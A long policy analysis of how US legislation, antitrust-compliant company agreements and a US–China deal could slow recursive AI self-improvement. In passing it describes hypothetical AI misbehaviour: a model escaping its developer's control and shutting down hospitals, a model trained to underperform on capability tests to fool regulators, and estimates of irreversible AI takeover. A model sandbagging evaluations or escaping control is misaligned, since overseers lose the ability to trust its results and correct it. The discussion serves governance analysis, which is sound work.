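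The July text also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* include a model that evades its developer's control, so the secretary could act if M1 were about to escape. But if development accelerates gradually, with each generation taking 10% less time than the last, there may be no day on which anyone can call a catastrophe imminent, even though the danger is growing.

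### How the SAFE AI Act could limit the loop

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it to build its successor. Hashim and colleagues consider it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The bill would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. By requiring such oversight, the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

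A limit on capability growth might delay a company's use of its new models. Anthropic's unreleased models gained about 10.5 points on the company's own capability index between August and November 2026. Under a limit of 20 points a year, that gain would have had to take more than six months, so Anthropic could not have used the November model until February 2027. The company might not know a model's score until training finished, but it could then wait to use the model until the limit allowed that score.

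The power over inputs may be more useful, because the regulator can check inputs before a model exists. The regulator could limit the compute used for capability research. It could perhaps also set a waiting period like the one Amodei wants, by arguing that a model used for research is an input to its successor. A company would dispute this, so the sponsors would do well to write waiting periods into the bill.

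Two features weaken the draft. First, the regulator may set these limits but does not have to. An administration that wanted to win an AI race could leave them unused, and the law would then not slow recursive self-improvement. Second, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the limits could not apply until September 2028, six months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

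The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might then claim damages without proving that OpenAI was careless. This would discourage some risky uses of M1, but a company still could not pay damages that exceed its own value after a disaster.

### Narrower proposals

Other bills would help in an emergency or before a release. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. An order to slow down could in principle restrict M1's research, but the power is meant for certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI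 companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want compulsory Department of Energy tests for powerful models before they go on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a compute threshold would determine which developers must take part. Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. This would limit the future supply of chips, but a company could still run the loop on the chips it already has, and M1 could find methods that use them more efficiently.

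### What a full domestic regime would need

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, explains in more detail how a regulator could use such powers. Under its proposal, the regulator would start with the simplest measure and replace it as the government became more competent. That first measure is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Auditors would have to make few judgements, because any training run would break the rule.

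The next step allows some research. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. For a company with 100,000 chips, that leaves 5,000 for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips, so the company effectively has 10,000. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, an unregulated company would effectively have 66,000. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, a model that takes the unregulated company 60 days would take the regulated one about 154. That 94-day delay is about twice the longest delay a 90-day waiting period could cause with a model that doubles the speed of research.

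Requiring publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety work from capability work. If a company used its safety chips to find a better training method, it would pay for all the research and then have to share the method with every rival. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published its work, with a few approved exceptions. But too much openness could make the research worse, since safety staff might avoid experiments on the company's real systems for fear of revealing secrets. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

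A regulator would also have to close less obvious loopholes. The company could sell M1 to a friendly start-up, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The company could also train M1 to do badly on tests of research ability, to make the rules look as if they were working. Auditors could check for this by training a copy of M1 on research tasks and seeing whether its score rose sharply.

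The group's final step is a direct limit on risk. In its example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation in one country could reduce this to about 40%. From these figures, the group derives a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If all three stay at the limit and their risks are independent, the combined risk reaches about 30% after one year and 40% after 17 months. These probabilities are the group's judgements, and no experiment supports them. The group also warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule that gives every company the same percentages would make this harder.

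The SAFE AI Act could authorise much of this system, because it provides for evaluators inside companies and for limits on inputs. The two differ most in timing. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a basic pause with almost no preparation, and recommends starting pilot schemes now for anything more complicated. On that view, the 18-month delay makes sense for detailed standards but not for the simplest limits.

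Casar has faced the objection that a domestic pause would let China win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A pause under domestic law could therefore last about a year before the United States had to speed up again or reach an agreement. The estimate is uncertain and depends partly on whether American companies can stop China from stealing their models.

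### Constitutional objections

**Free speech.** American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called an earlier bill to license AI models a prior restraint and "abjectly unconstitutional". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, replied that Cato could be expected to say so, and compared the warning to crying wolf. He gave a reason to discount Cato's opinion but did not answer the legal objection. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a model's answers to the public look more like speech than the output of most machines does.

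The better reply is that these laws regulate dangerous conduct. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court assumed that the law burdened speech, but upheld it because it served national security and did not target what anyone said. Congress could defend a licence in the same way if the regulator assessed a model's ability to attack computers and ignored the views expressed in its output. Speed also matters, because in 1965 the court required film censors to decide quickly and go promptly to a judge. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly proposes prompt judicial review after any use of emergency powers.

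This objection is much weaker against rules on internal use. Training code that M1 writes for M2 on the company's own computers is not addressed to the public, and the company's staff remain free to publish their ideas. A waiting period is therefore easier to defend than a licence for release, and it would also slow the loop more. The AI Futures Project's rule on publishing safety research has a different weakness, because it would compel companies to speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Technical results are less controversial than those categories, and a company could more easily object that the rule takes its trade secrets.

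**Vagueness.** A criminal law must tell people what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because nobody could reliably tell which crimes carried a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" has the same defect when a 20-year sentence may depend on it. Congress could address this by punishing only those who knowingly exceed a published test score, or by letting companies ask for a ruling before they train a model. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil rules, but vague terms still delay enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government has not settled which incidents must be reported.

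Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency a principle to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking this rule only in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. A related doctrine is a greater threat to these bills. In 2022 the court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of great economic importance, and slowing the AI industry is surely one. The SAFE AI Act meets this test better than a general instruction to keep AI safe would, because it explicitly mentions limits on growth in capabilities. It would be easier to defend in court if it also said what danger justifies a limit and how the regulator should set it.

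The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts also raise the question of whether private verifiers may exercise public power. Courts generally allow private bodies to help an agency as long as the agency makes the final decision. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be licensed and supervised by the Commerce Department, which should be enough if a developer can appeal to the department. None of the three objections seems likely to defeat a carefully written law on internal use. The criminal ban on superintelligence is the most open to legal challenge, mainly because of how it defines superintelligence.

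### Prospects in the new Congress

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed a House committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that has not become law will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

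Democrats will control both chambers from that date, which should help these bills through committees. Maria Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI in October, including action against catastrophic risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three main proposals that include a regulator. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not put his name to her revised bill.

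A president can also veto what Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, also wants light regulation, but the number of votes needed for an override supports the point. An override needs two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A party with 230 seats in the House would need 60 members of the other party. In September, President Trump was still describing AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

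Sponsors could attach a narrow measure to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence budget, or combine it with something else he wants. The Senate negotiators' draft described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would combine a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, which the administration has long sought. Many safety groups would resist that exchange. ARI (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, tests before both internal and external deployment, and continued freedom for states to go further. States may also act before Congress does. California senators have proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

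Even if Trump signed a bill, its main powers would go to his own commerce secretary. If the SAFE AI Act passed in its present form in late July 2027, its 18-month delay would end in late January 2029, just after the next president takes office.

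## Agreements between AI companies and the limits of competition law

AI companies could agree to slow down long before Congress requires it, but a binding agreement might violate American antitrust law. Companies may share safety findings, slow down separately, and jointly ask the government to limit the pace of AI development. A private agreement to delay research would slow recursive self-improvement more than any of these, but it carries the most legal risk.

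### The open letter and the answers to Amodei

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter argues that this is needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

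On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The list copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 and names OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expected pacing to become necessary only "at some point in the future".

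In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. A waiver for conversations would not clearly protect an agreement to delay anything.

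Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter as evidence (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation.

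The plaintiffs' case looks weak. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints like theirs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and the few executives who praised an essay on the same day did not promise each other anything specific. But a company considering a real agreement now knows how quickly someone might sue.

### A 60-day agreement under the Sherman Act

Suppose Alpha and Beta, the two developers in the earlier game, sign such an agreement with a third developer, Gamma. Each promises not to use a new model for capability research until 60 days after finishing it, though it may sell the model immediately. A shared auditor checks their logs, and any company that cheats pays the others $500 million. Each wait would delay the next model by 10 to 30 days, according to the earlier formula.

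Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrains competition unreasonably. If Alpha waited 60 days on its own initiative, there would be no agreement and Section 1 would not apply. Here the companies have signed a contract, so the agreement is easy to prove. Felstead (2026) sees this as the central difficulty in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, because the commitments, checks and penalties that make a joint pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

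Courts judge the second point in one of two main ways. They condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, which means without listening to any justification. Rivals who fix prices, divide up customers or jointly limit output fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which works in steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition in a particular market.
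2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff may show that the companies could get the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.
4. If the plaintiff cannot show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Defendants win most cases under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often settles the outcome.

A joint limit on output is suspect because it has the same effect as fixing prices. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes more expensive. Joint limits on innovation are suspect for a similar reason, because customers benefit when each company fears that a rival will overtake it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and gave up the alleged arrangement.

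Lawyers for the subscribers would call the 60-day agreement a limit on output and ask the court to condemn it *per se*. Felstead considers *per se* condemnation a serious risk for any formal agreement to pause. Alpha's lawyers could answer that all three companies remain free to sell whatever they have built, at any price, and to continue their research with older models. The Supreme Court reserves *per se* treatment for kinds of agreement that courts know well, and no court has yet judged a waiting period for AI. The 60-day agreement is therefore more likely to be judged under the rule of reason than a full pause, in which rivals promise to stop developing products altogether.

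A good chance of winning in court may not be enough for a cautious company, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose the three companies have 30 million paying subscribers in the United States, and a court finds that the delay reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year. The loss would be $360 million, which the court would triple to $1.08 billion. The subscribers could collect the whole sum from Alpha, which could not force Beta and Gamma to contribute. The subscribers would struggle to prove any loss, since they pay for the models on sale today. Still, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so Alpha's lawyers could reasonably regard slowing down with Beta as a greater legal risk than racing against it.

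### Why a safety defence might fail

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous.

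Alpha's most natural defence is that racing to build AI is dangerous, which is very close to the argument that failed for the engineers. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down. One answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that the 1978 ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

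Felstead suggests that AI might be distinguished from the engineers' case because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The size of the harm is a better distinction. An engineering firm or its insurer can usually pay for the damage from one bridge collapse, whereas an AI disaster could cost far more than the developer is worth, so lawsuits deter the developer less. But that is an argument for regulating the industry, and in 1978 the court in effect told the engineers to take such arguments to Congress.

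Alpha could instead defend the agreement as good for competition. Customers want models that do not cheat or attack other people's computers, and they cannot easily check this. If the 60 days make the next model more trustworthy, customers get a better product. The Supreme Court took a similar argument seriously in 1999, in a case about a dentists' association that had restricted its members' advertising. It asked for a closer look at the restrictions, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims.

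This defence is weakest at the third step of the rule of reason. The plaintiffs would ask why Alpha could not test the new model for 60 days while also using it for capability research. Alpha would need evidence that a flawed model can pass its flaws on to its successor before the testers find them. It would also have to explain why each company could not wait on its own, and the letter's point about competitive pressure would help with that.

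### From sharing findings to a joint delay

Companies run little risk under competition law when they tell each other what went wrong with their models. If one company, Alpha, warns another, Beta, that a certain training task taught its model to cheat, neither has promised to sell less or develop more slowly. The risk rises if Alpha adds that the model will go on sale in March for $30 a month, because Beta could then plan its own prices and dates around that. Companies have begun to share information about problems with their models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have limited the exercise to released models for fear of regulators. In April 2026, they and Google were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, about attempts to copy their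 models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Common testing standards are somewhat riskier. If the three companies adopt the same test of whether a model can evade monitoring, and each decides for itself what to do about the result, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and approve the arrangement. But companies can use standards to keep rivals out. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The company had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to exclude plastic conduit from a national code. If a safety test cost $100 million and only Alpha, Beta and Gamma could afford it, they would face the same accusation.

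Companies are most exposed under competition law when they have to stop work because of a rival's result. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out such a scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides freely whether to pause, and a great deal if they sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company has its own contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend but still not safe. In 2015 an appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among publishers to raise the price of e-books, even though each publisher had signed a separate contract with Apple.

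| Cooperation | Lower-risk version | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Describing how a model learned to cheat | Adding prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common testing standards | Each company decides what to do about a bad result | A test that newcomers cannot afford, or a duty to stop after failing |
| Joint delay | Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Direct promises, with fines for cheating |

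### Lawful ways to slow down

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The simplest way for them to slow down is to make separate promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. If Alpha announces a 60-day wait and Beta decides to do the same after seeing Alpha keep its word, they have not made an agreement. In the second version of the game, pacing was Alpha's better choice if it thought Beta was more than two-thirds likely to pace. Public reports by embedded evaluators could raise Alpha's confidence above that level without any contract.

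The companies would still have to be careful about what they say. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same has a similar form, though it concerns safety rather than prices. An unconditional promise with a fixed review date would be safer. The evaluators should also publish their findings, because they could become part of a conspiracy if they carried private assurances between companies. The drawback of separate promises is that any company can withdraw at any time.

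Alpha, Beta and Gamma could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in this kind of guidance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC aimed to answer some requests within seven days, so the process can be quick. But a favourable letter would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department could later change its position.

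Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. In its submission, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who wants clear rules to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Officials have sent mixed signals. In April the department's antitrust chief was open to "creative solutions" but intended to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Five months later FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulation together, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust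 exemptions*.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies if it finds a direct threat to national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must also find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that then follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims from subscribers. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Unlike most of the act, section 708 does not expire.

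The economist Samuel Hammond favours an agreement of this kind. In remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he proposes a consortium that would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. This kind of agreement is the best legal fit for the 60-day agreement, but the companies cannot use it without the president's support. Trump has so far preferred promises like the White House accord. The government brokered that accord, but it does not by itself protect anyone from an antitrust suit. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known of their price-fixing and tacitly approved it.

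Encouragement from state politicians does not shield an agreement from federal antitrust law either. A state can do that only by clearly authorising the agreement in legislation and having officials actively supervise it. In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together on pacing, writing that coordinated initiatives were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

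Rivals may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning since 1961. The July letter is such a petition. The protection covers only the request, so companies that lobbied for a 60-day wait and privately agreed to start waiting before the law required it would be liable for the private agreement. If Congress imposed the wait, each company would be obeying the law and there would be no conspiracy. Felstead calls a legal duty to wait the cleanest solution, though he does not expect it soon.

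Congress could instead permit the agreement without requiring it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would amend it to allow temporary restrictions with a demonstrable link to a specific danger. Senator Hawley, who wants compulsory testing of powerful models, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Congress may therefore find it easier to require a delay than to let companies agree on one.

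### The same agreement in Europe

The three companies would also have to consider Article 101 of the EU treaty, which applies to agreements that restrict competition in the EU, even if the companies sign them in California. It expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so an agreement to wait before starting research is an obvious target. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $200 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue.

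Under the written exception in European law, the companies would have to prove that their agreement contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market. A wait that makes models safer might qualify, since the companies would still compete on price and quality. Indispensability would probably be the hardest condition to meet, because the Commission could ask why a 30-day wait, or three separate promises, would not be enough.

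### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Many critics think the leading companies want to slow the race because they are ahead. Trump administration officials called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares AI safety rules to an approval process for generic drugs that brand-name drugmakers had designed to be too expensive for their rivals.

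Amodei replied to this charge in an August post on X, which The Code archived. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and gave SB 53's revenue threshold as an example. He added that Anthropic would like pacing to apply only to the very best models.

Suppose a fourth developer, Delta, is 120 days behind Alpha, Beta and Gamma, and each 60-day wait delays the three leaders' next model by 30 days. If Delta does not have to wait, it catches up after four generations, or after twelve if each wait delays the leaders by only 10 days. An agreement that binds only the leaders therefore helps Delta, but one that also made Delta pay for the same evaluators and audits while it was still behind might not. Even an agreement that binds only the leaders would weaken competition among them, because each could spend less and still avoid being overtaken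 by the other two. Their customers would lose some of the benefits of competition, whether or not Delta caught up.

Karpf objects to the leader setting the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also distrusts the embedded evaluators. The government requires banks to have supervisors in their offices and can fine the banks, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators. Karpf expects the evaluators to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what its staff earn. If industry money raises their pay to match, they are not independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud.

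Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he asked for binding legislation. Both men now think someone outside the industry should be able to enforce the rules. Karpf's worry about the evaluators is still reasonable, because Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's assessors, who declined it. A public agency could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all large developers, and barring them from working for those companies for some years afterwards.

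Verification alone would not fully answer Karpf. An honest auditor can confirm that Alpha waited 60 days, but not that Alpha, Beta and Gamma chose 60 days for the public's benefit rather than their own. If a public agency set the length of the wait instead, after hearing from Delta, the subscribers and independent researchers, the companies would no longer need an agreement that a court might strike down.

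## An agreement between the United States and China

A public agency could impose the same waiting period on every American developer, but not on developers in China. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to tell each other about incidents, but neither commitment limits recursive self-improvement (RSI). Several private proposals would limit it, and they differ mostly in what China would get for slowing down and how much of its lead the United States would give up.

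Suppose American developers are six months ahead, within the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months, and a new law halves their pace. Over the next year they would make six months' worth of progress at the old pace, while Chinese developers, if they didn't slow down, would make twelve months' worth and catch up. But a domestic limit would also leave China with weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal, as the AI Futures Project points out. If this cut China's pace by a quarter, catching up would take two years. The group would still begin with a domestic limit. Washington could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and loosen the limit if China sped up.

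### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua reported that they agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but they signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

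Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The visit nevertheless produced two written commitments, one setting up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and the other to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own version, and the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

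The record of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November is less clear. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but this is his own remark, not a joint promise. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account mentions neither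 agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

| Date in 2026 | Commitment or claim | Form | Limit on RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Hold a dialogue on AI | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement | None |
| September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments | None |
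| September | Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | None |
| November | Keep AI under human control | Xi's remark in China's written account | None |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" | Press report of the talks | None known |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | None |

Before the May summit, Bessent named "runaway AI" as one of two key risks for the leaders to discuss, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece by Mark Beall in Townhall. This is the closest an official has come to addressing recursive self-improvement. "Runaway AI" could cover an intelligence explosion, but the phrase does not appear in the September text on AI.

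The incident channel could still be useful if self-improvement went wrong. Suppose M1, the San Francisco company's unreleased model, escaped and shut down hospitals in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. The channel would not cover a self-improvement loop that was running as its developer intended. The governments could discuss such loops in the dialogue, which covers risks in general, as the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged.

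### Export controls and Amodei's offer

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, because developers need large numbers of them to train and run frontier models. The policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. The Carnegie Endowment observed that he apparently got nothing from China in return. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. That many could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about a day and a half. But Stan reports that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September 2026, and the United States tightened its restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

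Amodei would keep the controls. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, and tighten security at American companies. These measures are meant to preserve a lead that gives the companies room to slow down. According to the summary in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, he would combine them with a deal in which both countries:

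- ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons;
- test models before release for cyber risks, biological risks and misalignment;
- accept a speed limit on RSI;
- can pause AI development together if the risks become too high.

China would give up little by accepting the first of these, because it has no interest in letting terrorists design a plague and the ban would not change which country is ahead. The speed limit would be harder for China to accept, because Amodei wants pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which in effect means asking China to stay second.

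### Trading chips for a ban on RSI

LawAI considers it self-defeating to combine export controls on chips with an agreement to limit AI-assisted research. If American developers have ten chips for every Chinese one, China's best hope is to find better algorithms. A tenfold gain in efficiency that the Americans did not match would make up for the missing chips. The agreement would make such a gain much less likely, while export controls would still restrict China's access to chips. China would therefore do better to refuse the agreement and continue its research without the limit.

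LawAI therefore proposes to exchange one restriction for the other:

1. The United States keeps its export controls during the negotiations, so that it has something to offer.
2. Both countries ban RSI, which LawAI defines broadly as the use of AI to automate AI development.
3. In return, the United States lets China buy from the world's supply of chips on the same terms as American companies.
4. China increases its computing power until the two countries are roughly equal. Neither then expects the other to dominate it, so both have a reason to keep to the ban.

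LawAI accepts that Chinese developers might catch up quickly or even take the lead. It thinks any safety deal would probably mean accepting parity with China.

The part of the argument about algorithms is open to doubt. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many researchers. Without a limit on RSI, American companies might find the better algorithms first and increase their lead. In that case, China could gain from a limit even if the export controls remained, though it would surely ask for chips as well.

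LawAI's definition of RSI is also too broad to enforce, since it covers the daily work of every leading developer. A workable treaty would need a narrower rule, such as a waiting period or a minimum amount of human control.

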